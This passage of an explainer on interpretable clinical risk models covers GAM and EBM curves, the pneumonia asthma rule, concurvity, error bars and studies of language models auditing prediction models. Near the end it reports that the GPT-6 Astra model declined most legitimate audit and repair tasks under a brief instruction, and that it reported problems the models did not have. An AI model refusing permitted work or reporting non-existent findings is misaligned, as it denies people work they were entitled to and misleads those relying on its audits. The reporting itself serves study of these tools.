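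The greedy model also made worse predictions for some small groups. Chang and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what actually happened. The greedy model's loss was 0.5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall, but 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants. The 6.5% figure is weak evidence, because one person could account for nearly all of it if the greedy model gave that person's actual outcome a probability of 20% and the ordinary EBM gave it 50%. For the 11 Native American defendants, the greedy model's loss was 2.3% lower.

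A census dataset for predicting income has larger groups and gives better evidence. The greedy model's loss there was 5.3% higher overall, 7.1% higher for 311 Native Americans and 19% higher for 271 people in the "other" category. In medicine, the same thing could happen to patients with a rare illness. Their graph would be flat and their scores wrong, but the AUC would hardly change.

To find out which curves were right, Chang and colleagues kept the patients' real features but generated artificial outcomes from a fitted GAM, so they knew the true curves. They did this with five kinds of GAM. Each time, they scored the algorithms by how close their curves were to the truth, from 0 for the worst algorithm to 100 for the best. The table gives each algorithm's lowest score across the five, next to its AUC on the real pneumonia outcomes.

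| Algorithm | AUC, pneumonia | Lowest curve score, pneumonia | Lowest curve score, average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused lasso | 0.853 | 64.4 | 53.8 |
| XGBoost, one feature per tree | 0.850 | 60.2 | 52.2 |
| EBM | 0.853 | 40.0 | 38.1 |
| Spline GAM | 0.852 | 3.6 | 35.1 |
| Greedy EBM | 0.847 | 0 | 22.8 |

On the pneumonia data, the spline GAM's AUC is only 0.001 below the EBM's, but the spline GAM was almost the worst at recovering at least one set of true curves. The EBM was not the best at this either. Chang and colleagues still recommend tree-based GAMs such as the EBM, after ranking the algorithms on six properties, including the ability to show sudden jumps.

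Every algorithm has trouble with jumps, in different ways. In the MIMIC-II intensive care data, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure has dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225, which Chang and colleagues attribute to doctors' treatment thresholds. The spline and fused lasso curves miss these dips. But when the true curve in the simulation was smooth, the tree-based models still drew a drop at 175 and a jump at 225, so the EBM's curve alone is not enough to establish that treatment changes at these values. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) reports jumps at the same three values using a different kind of algorithm, which makes the jumps more credible, although both analyses used the same patients.

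Retraining the same algorithm can also change the curves. *InstaSHAP* (2025) trained five additive models on 30 features from a version of MIMIC. Their accuracies ranged from 90.6% to 91.5%, but their curves varied more than those from a training method designed to handle correlated features. The paper infers that much of the variation came from correlations between features, but it did not test this separately.

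### One rule spread over several graphs

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, explain why correlated features have this effect. Suppose some function *h*₁ of the first feature is approximately equal to a sum of functions *h*ⱼ of the others. Then for any number Δ:

*f*₁(*x*₁) + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) ≈ [*f*₁(*x*₁) + Δ*h*₁(*x*₁)] + Σ [*f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) − Δ*h*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ)]

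The two sides make the same predictions from different curves. Statisticians call this concurvity, and the data cannot show which side is right.

In the pneumonia records, a likely source of it is the count of ten chronic conditions, which includes asthma. Suppose the records also listed all ten separately. The table shows contributions to the log-odds, before centring, in two invented models.

| Contribution | Model A | Model B |
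|---|---|---|
| Asthma | −0.2 | 0 |
| Each of the other nine conditions | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Each condition in the count | 0 | −0.2 |
| Total for a patient with only asthma | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Total for a patient with only heart failure | +0.1 | +0.1 |

Models A and B predict the same risk as each other for every patient. Model A shows the asthma rule plainly, but model B's asthma graph is flat. A careful reader of model B would notice that risk falls as the count rises, but could not tell from the graph that asthma was the reason. Flattening the count curve would correct the score for asthma but make the other scores wrong. For example, a patient with only heart failure would get +0.3 instead of +0.1. An EBM would probably end up between the two models because it rotates through the features.

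Zhang and colleagues tested how much such a substitution reduces accuracy. They simulated an outcome that depended directly on three features, one of which they had calculated from a fourth. When they replaced the calculated feature with the fourth, the average error rose from 0.528 to 0.539, about as much as it varied between runs. A reader of the model with the substitute would see a sensible curve for a feature that had no direct effect on the outcome.

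Pair terms provide another hiding place. In a second example from the same paper, the prediction is:

min(*x*₁, *x*₂) − 0.1*x*₁ − 0.1*x*₂

The first term would appear as a heat map and the other two as falling lines. If *x*₁ goes from 1 to 2 while *x*₂ stays at 2, the line for *x*₁ falls by 0.1 but the heat map rises by 1, so the prediction goes up by 0.9. A reader who looked only at the line would get the direction wrong. The graph for asthma could also mislead. If asthma lowered the log-odds by 0.4 in patients under 65 and raised them by 0.4 in older ones, and patients with asthma were split evenly between the two groups, the asthma graph would be flat. Only the heat map for age and asthma would show that the model predicts lower risk for younger patients with asthma.

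A model can also move part of a feature's own effect into its pair terms without changing any prediction. Some methods prevent this by making every row and column of a heat map average to zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that this rule does not solve the problem of correlated features.

A model with thousands of terms can split a flawed rule among so many overlapping features that the rule is too faint to see on any one graph. If 20 such features shared the asthma effect of −0.22 equally, each would contribute −0.011. A step that small would be invisible on a graph scaled to fit a fever contribution of 1.0.

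In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues gave up some accuracy to get a model that people could read. Their full GA2M for deaths in MIMIC-III had 714 single-feature curves and 254,540 pair terms, with an AUC of 0.872. At three minutes per graph, the pace of the later inspection in Münster, reading it would take more than six years of full-time work. They cut the model to 34 curves and 34 pair terms, which would take about three and a half hours to read, and the AUC fell to 0.850. Even the smaller model had overlapping features. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, appeared both as a total and as separate scores for its parts, so a reader had to consider several graphs together to judge one of them.

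### What error bars cover

An auditor who uses error bars to decide which odd shapes deserve attention can miss the effects of treatment, because bagged error bars only show how much a curve varies across training samples. With enough patients, the asthma rule would have narrow error bars, because hospitals consistently treated patients with asthma well.

Error bars can also make a real pattern look like chance when two features overlap. Suppose asthma and inhaler use share the effect of −0.22, and the split varies uniformly from run to run, from all in one term to all in the other. Each term would average −0.11, with error bars of two standard deviations from about −0.24 to +0.02. Since both ranges include zero, an auditor might dismiss both terms, although they add up to −0.22 in every run. The EBM's rotation reduces these swings but does not rule them out.

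The width of the bars is uncertain too. Caruana and colleagues already knew that bagging understates the uncertainty, and Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, add that it has no proof behind it. Their alternative changes how the EBM combines its trees. An ordinary EBM adds each new tree to a running total, while theirs averages them. If *t* is the *b*th tree for a feature and λ is the learning rate, the curve becomes:

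*f*(new) = ((*b* − 1)/*b*) × *f*(old) + (λ/*b*) × *t*

As the number of trees grows, the curve settles down, and its height at any point becomes a weighted sum of the training outcomes. The method can calculate the weights *r*, and from them a standard error:

standard error = σ × √(Σ *r*²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the random variation in the outcomes. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the curve. If the height at some age were simply the average outcome of 400 patients, each weight would be 1/400 and the standard error σ/20. (Some versions also scale the curve up again, because the averaging shrinks it.)

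Fang and colleagues compared the two methods in simulations with 1,000 cases and 5 to 20 features. Bagged intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 29% to 51% of the time. The new intervals contained it about 95% of the time but were five to seven times as wide.

This comparison may be unfair to bagging. The results cover whole predictions, not single curves. On real data, where nobody knows the true prediction, Fang and colleagues can only have counted how often an interval contained an individual outcome. If they did the same in the simulations, bagged intervals were bound to contain too few outcomes, because they describe uncertainty about the average and leave out the variation between individuals. The EBM's typical error rose only from 0.51 with 5 features to 0.58 with 20, which suggests that most of it came from this variation. The true shortfall for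 a curve could therefore be much smaller than these figures imply.

The new method can't yet provide intervals for the pneumonia model. It applies to outcomes measured on a continuous scale, such as weight. Fang and colleagues leave yes-or-no outcomes, such as death, and pair terms that share features to later work. Their proofs also require that features not closely duplicate one another, which excludes asthma and inhalers.

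### Whether readers notice flaws

A curve that clearly shows a flaw is useful only if the reader recognizes the flaw. Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this with 11 data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They planted flaws in a census dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Six participants examined a GAM from InterpretML, and the other five used SHAP, which explains a black-box model's predictions by estimating how much each feature contributed to them. The table combines the results for both groups.

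| Problem in the data | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| The average age, 38, replaced the true age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Two features recorded the same education | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours came in arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| The data from 1994 might not suit current use | 10 of 11 |

These rates are low, considering that the researchers had asked about the relevant features. For the first problem, they asked how age and income were related, and the graph had a spike at age 38. The artificial drop in the P/F ratio curve in MIMIC-II has a similar cause to that spike, but a hospital's auditor would have no such question to guide them. Most participants also missed the third problem, a simple case of two features sharing one effect.

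Kaur and colleagues also surveyed 197 data scientists and found that they trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the graphs showed. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers had replaced the explanations with nonsense, although this was less common among the more experienced ones. A hospital should therefore not leave deployment decisions to the people who built the model and its graphs.

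Doctors know more medicine than the data scientists but may have less practice reading such graphs. In the 2020 study, Hegselmann and colleagues recruited 12 doctors at the Münster hospital, gave them a ten-minute video introduction, and asked them about eight of the 68 graphs in the smaller model. Four followed medical knowledge and four contradicted it. The doctors read values off the graphs correctly 91% of the time. They judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the graphs correctly, where guessing would give 50%, yet their median rating of their own understanding was "certain".

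When Hegselmann and colleagues asked doctors whether each graph belonged in the model, the doctors' agreement was 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some doctors wanted to keep most graphs and treat the predictions with caution, and others accepted only graphs that matched their medical knowledge. This supports the later Münster team's view that other reviewers would have removed different curves.

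The 12 doctors worked alone and could not investigate the data, so a team with four hours to discuss the graphs might agree more. The study also tested whether doctors understood a graph's shape, but not whether they could recognize that treatment had produced that shape, as an auditor must do with the asthma rule.

A doctor who receives a single prediction has a different task from someone auditing the curves, and a readable model may even be a disadvantage for it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 members of the public estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model's weights.

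People who saw a model with only two features were better at guessing what it would predict. But the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights corrected this mistake less than people who did not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, in which participants estimated every price before they saw the model. It happened again in a fourth, except when a message warned people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

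The danger is plausible at a bedside, although the experiments involved apartment buyers rather than doctors, and a linear model is simpler than a set of curves. A list of contributions headed by fever and age could distract a doctor from the asthma entry at the bottom. The experiments suggest that a hospital could have doctors make their own estimate first, or display a warning when a patient has asthma.

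The weights did help the researchers. They chose the apartment with three bathrooms because the weights showed that the model would overvalue it, and they note that this would have been harder with a black-box model. Reading the model worked for people who took the time to look for its mistakes, which supports auditing a model before doctors use it.

### Surprising patterns that are correct

An auditor who deletes every surprising curve will also delete some correct ones. *Neural Additive Models* gives a likely example from MIMIC-II, in which patients with AIDS had a lower risk of dying in intensive care. The researchers asked doctors, who thought the pattern was probably correct. AIDS is more treatable than other reasons for admission, so a patient admitted because of it is probably in less danger than the others.

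This pattern looks much like the asthma rule on a graph, and a reviewer who removed curves that contradicted medical knowledge could easily have removed it. That would make the model worse at forecasting deaths in intensive care. But by the doctors' explanation, the pattern applies only to people admitted because of AIDS. A GAM without a suitable pair term subtracts the same amount from the risk score of a patient with AIDS admitted for a severe heart attack, who is not safer for having AIDS. Setting the term to zero would be wrong for people admitted because of AIDS, so a better repair would let the effect depend on the reason for admission.

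The doctors explained the AIDS result after seeing it, as happened with asthma. Comparing patients with and without AIDS who were admitted for the same reason would test the explanation. If the doctors are right, most of the difference in risk should disappear.

No one knows how often experts delete correct patterns. The near-zero agreement among the 12 doctors in Münster suggests that whether a correct curve is kept depends largely on who reviews it. Researchers could measure the deletion rate with the method Chang and colleagues used for their simulations. They could generate outcomes from known curves, include some surprising effects that are real and some that appear only because of treatment, and count how many of each kind doctors remove.

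## Whether the flaws can be found without a readable model

People can miss a flawed rule even when they can see every curve. A black-box model has no curves to read, so they have to test it on invented patients and study the predictions. The Pittsburgh team decided not to use its neural network on patients because nobody could read it. Testing with invented patients could have exposed the asthma rule in that network, but only if someone had thought to test asthma or had checked every feature in turn.

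### The argument over readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against using a black-box model and fitting a simpler one to explain it. The explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box. If the two agree for 90% of patients, a doctor cannot tell whether the next patient is among the other 10%.

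An explanation can also match the predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial score for predicting reoffending, and concluded that the score depended on race. Rudin thinks it may depend only on features such as age, which are correlated with race. Anyone using an explanation to look for errors also has to check two models, the original and the one that explains it.

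Cynthia Rudin doubts that black-box models are usually more accurate on tables of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. She proposes banning black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions where a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require sellers of black-box models to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Tabular foundation models have recently taken the lead in accuracy, so the ban would cover fewer black-box models today.

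Some bioethicists reply that medicine often relies on treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons treating breast cancer removed far more tissue than necessary because of a plausible theory about how the disease recurs, until trials refuted that theory. On this view, testing matters more than explanation, and choosing a simpler but less accurate model leads to more deaths.

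The argument works for drugs because trials compare what happens to patients. The usual test of a risk model compares its predictions with past records, and the asthma rule makes those predictions more accurate. Testing a model can therefore replace reading it only if the test is a trial of the model's effect on care. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black-box models that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

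One of Rudin's own examples suggests that people can find flaws in a black-box model. By her account, researchers found that their neural network for chest X-rays relied on the word "portable" on the images, which indicates the type of machine and not the state of the lungs. She uses the case to argue for models that people can interpret or at least explain.

### How to question a black-box model

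The simplest method is to change one input and watch the output. To test for the asthma rule, an auditor runs every patient through the model twice, with and without asthma, and averages the difference in log-odds:

average effect = (1/*n*) × Σ [*f*(*x*, asthma = 1) − *f*(*x*, asthma = 0)]

Changing a patient's record from no asthma to asthma would shift the pneumonia EBM's score by about −0.22 for every patient. The same test could have been run on the Pittsburgh network, which had about 600 weights. Running all 9,847 training patients through it twice, once with asthma and once without, would have taken about 12 million multiplications, far fewer than training it took. The team could have confirmed this way that the network had learned the asthma rule, once the rule learner's output had made them think of asthma.

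A program can reduce the need for that kind of luck by testing every feature in turn and listing the effects. If the network had learned what the later GAM did, chest pain and chronic lung disease would have appeared on the list with minus signs too. A doctor would still have to recognize which signs looked wrong, just as with the GAM's curves. The list would miss a rule whose effects in younger and older patients cancel out in the average. A program could test combinations of features too, but 46 features form 15,180 groups of three alone, and nobody could read all the results.

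A query needs to change overlapping features together. In the earlier invented model with a flat asthma graph, switching on asthma alone would show no effect. Raising the count of chronic conditions by one as well would show an effect of −0.2, so the right query can reveal a rule that the asthma graph doesn't show. Changing asthma alone also creates an impossible patient, who has asthma but no chronic conditions, and a black-box model's prediction for that patient is weak evidence about real ones.

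A second method is to compare the predictions for a subgroup with some reference. Recorded death rates don't expose the asthma rule, just as ordinary test data doesn't, but the asthma patients' predicted risk looks too low when compared with the risk their other features imply.

The third method is to fit a GAM to the black-box model's predictions instead of to the patients' outcomes, and then read the curves. This additive surrogate, *g*, minimizes

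Σ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²

A surrogate model's R² is the share of the variation in the black-box model's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces. Rudin's objection applies to the remainder, but an auditor can measure the remainder and search it for subgroups.

Queries also work on a commercial model that returns only predictions. Readability doesn't help a hospital if the owner keeps the model secret. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes a way for companies to give a true reason for each decision while revealing as little as possible about the rest of a readable model.

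### The blinded test of November 2026

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether a language model could do this questioning by itself. They used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries in the 1990s. For each of two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, they trained a logistic regression, an EBM, boosted trees and a neural network on the first 11,749 patients. On later patients, all eight models had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794, so here the black-box models were no more accurate than the readable ones.

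From each of these eight clean models they made three flawed copies, 24 in all, by adding a function δ to the log-odds:

*f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + δ(*x*)

The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could write code that sent invented patients to a model, but it saw only the predictions that came back. It audited each of the 32 models three times, in separate sessions that took a median of 16 minutes and 12 tool calls. The instructions did not mention planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the rules for judging the replies before the first run, used a program to apply them, and wrote an ordinary audit script for comparison.

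| Planted flaw | Example | Found by Astra | Found by the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds lowered by 1.0 for a subgroup | Women who had lost half their field of vision | 8 of 8 models | 8 of 8 |
| Effect of a known risk factor reversed | Older age lowers the risk of death | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Log-odds raised or lowered by 1.0 above a cut-off | Risk jumps above age 69 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). Its three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 successes in 24 models, with a 95% interval from 80% to 99%. All three misses came from one logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder (trouble judging where things are). This was the smallest of the reversals, from +0.29 to −0.29 on average. The asthma effect in the pneumonia data is even smaller, at about −0.22, so the high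 success rate may not hold for an effect of that size.

The script found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. But Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, and they gave it a list of ten established risk factors whose effects should not be negative. A similar script for pneumonia would report the asthma rule as a reversal only if someone had put asthma on the list. Astra had to supply the medical knowledge itself. Its instructions described the same three kinds of problem, though, so the test does not show whether it would find other kinds.

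### False alarms and long descriptions

Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 655 (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. They later looked into the failures and found that 412 described something real but smaller than the check required, and 79 were true of at least 5% of patients. The other 164 (15% of the checkable reports) described problems that they could not find in the models.

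Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs, which would help a hospital that knew its model was flawed. But it also listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. The first item on those lists passed the check in 6 runs, and in 11 the model had no such problem. Astra reported the most problems in the EBMs, averaging 22.5 per run against 1.5 for the logistic regressions, because EBM curves consist of small steps and most of its reports were about steps.

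Each audit also produced a surrogate of the model. Astra's surrogates had an average R² of 0.976, against 0.959 for an analyst's. They were also much longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42. Each term was a slope, a bend in a line or a product of two features, so a doctor would have to combine several to see one curve. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) found that language models trying to work out hidden programs and equations also often overcomplicated the answer, and often overlooked part of the system.

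Liu and Yang also had Astra list relationships in the clean models that medical knowledge would not predict. Of these 601 relationships, 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. A conventional statistical scan produced a shorter list, of which 28% held. When both lists were limited to relationships that also held in the training data, the figures were 33% for Astra's list and 30% for the scan's. Testing relationships on later patients can remove chance findings, but not flawed rules like the asthma one, which hold in those patients too.

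The test covered one language model and one much-studied trial, whose results Astra may have known. The planted flaws were large and artificial and, unlike the asthma rule, contradicted the patients' records. That difference matters less than it seems, because Astra never saw any outcomes and had to judge the predictions against medical knowledge, as a doctor would with the asthma rule.

One flaw in an earlier experiment came from the data. In Liu and Yang (2026), *Computation, not weight access*, simulated records of brain haemorrhage left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. A small neural network learned from these records that the women were at low risk. Astra identified the group in all three runs with only query access and in all three runs where it could also see the weights. A script that searched every combination of up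 to three yes-or-no features, with an optional age limit, also found women farmers, but set the age limit at 70 instead of 65.

The instructions mattered as much as the access. With no calculation tool and a one-sentence general instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks. One of its arguments was that nobody can say a group's risk is too low without a reference, which is mathematically correct. Astra stopped refusing when Liu and Yang told it to choose a reference and state it.

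### Language models that read GAM curves

Researchers first tried language models as auditors on readable models. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia GAM one at a time, as text listing the curve's height for each range of values. They asked it to point out surprises, explain them and suggest repairs. The whole model was too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so GPT-4 summarized each curve and then combined the summaries.

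In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) measured how well this worked. GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and identified the largest jump in 27 of 31 curves, while the older GPT-3.5 read 3 values correctly and identified 9 jumps. GPT-4 also flagged the fall in risk at high creatinine levels, and suggested that there might be too few such patients or that they might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer accurate and potentially useful. To check that GPT-4 was not relying on memory, they reversed the curve for sex in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. GPT-4 described the reversed curve correctly and called it counterintuitive.

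GPT-4 was asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old with pneumonia, and it converted the age contribution of 0.29 to a probability of 57.2%. Lengerich and colleagues marked this as correct, but it leaves out the baseline of about −2.1, which lowers the risk to about 14%. The pneumonia records were never public, but published papers describe them, so GPT-4's training data may have included accounts of their odd patterns. Its success on those curves is therefore weak evidence that it would recognize a flawed rule nobody had written about.

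In 2024, Bordt and colleagues were unsure how to give a language model as much access to a black-box model as to a readable one. Query access, as in the 2026 tests, is one option. Curves still have an advantage, because an auditor can go through all of them but has to choose which queries to run.

### Repairing each kind of model

Once someone finds a flaw in a GAM, the model's owner can edit the term that contains it. The owner of a neural network can retrain it, edit its weights or correct its output from outside.

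Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, studied small networks that screened radiotherapy requests against four written rules. They planted flaws through the training data, for example by leaving out every case that broke only one particular rule. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, saw only the rules and the weights. It identified which rule the flaw affected in 16 of 18 networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of 3 of the 433 parameters. Fourteen of these repairs made no correct decision wrong in about 420,000 test requests. Retraining on correctly labelled requests could repair all 18 networks, but it changed nearly every parameter and so left little of the original network to compare.

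Some of the small edits used such large weights that they failed in 16-bit arithmetic, a format that makes networks run faster. In most of these cases, the network then sent every request to automated planning, including those that needed a physicist. Opus also cleared only two of the five healthy networks without being forced to answer.

Checking the networks against the written rules exposed every flawed one in under a second. This check was possible because the rules determined the right answer for any request. No such rules exist for predicting deaths from pneumonia.

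The aim of the experiment with women farmers was to raise their log-odds by 1.6 without changing anyone else's. Astra's best-controlled edits, made with a calculator, raised the women's log-odds by about 1.5 but shifted other patients' by 0.2 on average. A script did slightly better, raising the women's by 1.51 and shifting the others' by 0.13. A hospital could have hit the target exactly by adding 1.6 to the network's output for those women, without changing any weights. Liu and Yang planted their flaws in the stroke models in the same way.

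Correcting the output for asthma is harder in a black-box model, because the effect may vary from patient to patient. In a GAM without pair terms for asthma, adding 0.22 to the log-odds cancels the effect for every patient with asthma. If a network lowers the log-odds by 0.4 for younger patients and not at all for older ones, the same correction is too small for the younger patients and unnecessary for the older ones. The hospital can avoid this by using the predicted risk without asthma as a floor, as described earlier, although that prediction may involve a combination of features that is rare in the records. The hospital also has to repeat its queries whenever the supplier updates the model, since the old correction may not fit the new version.
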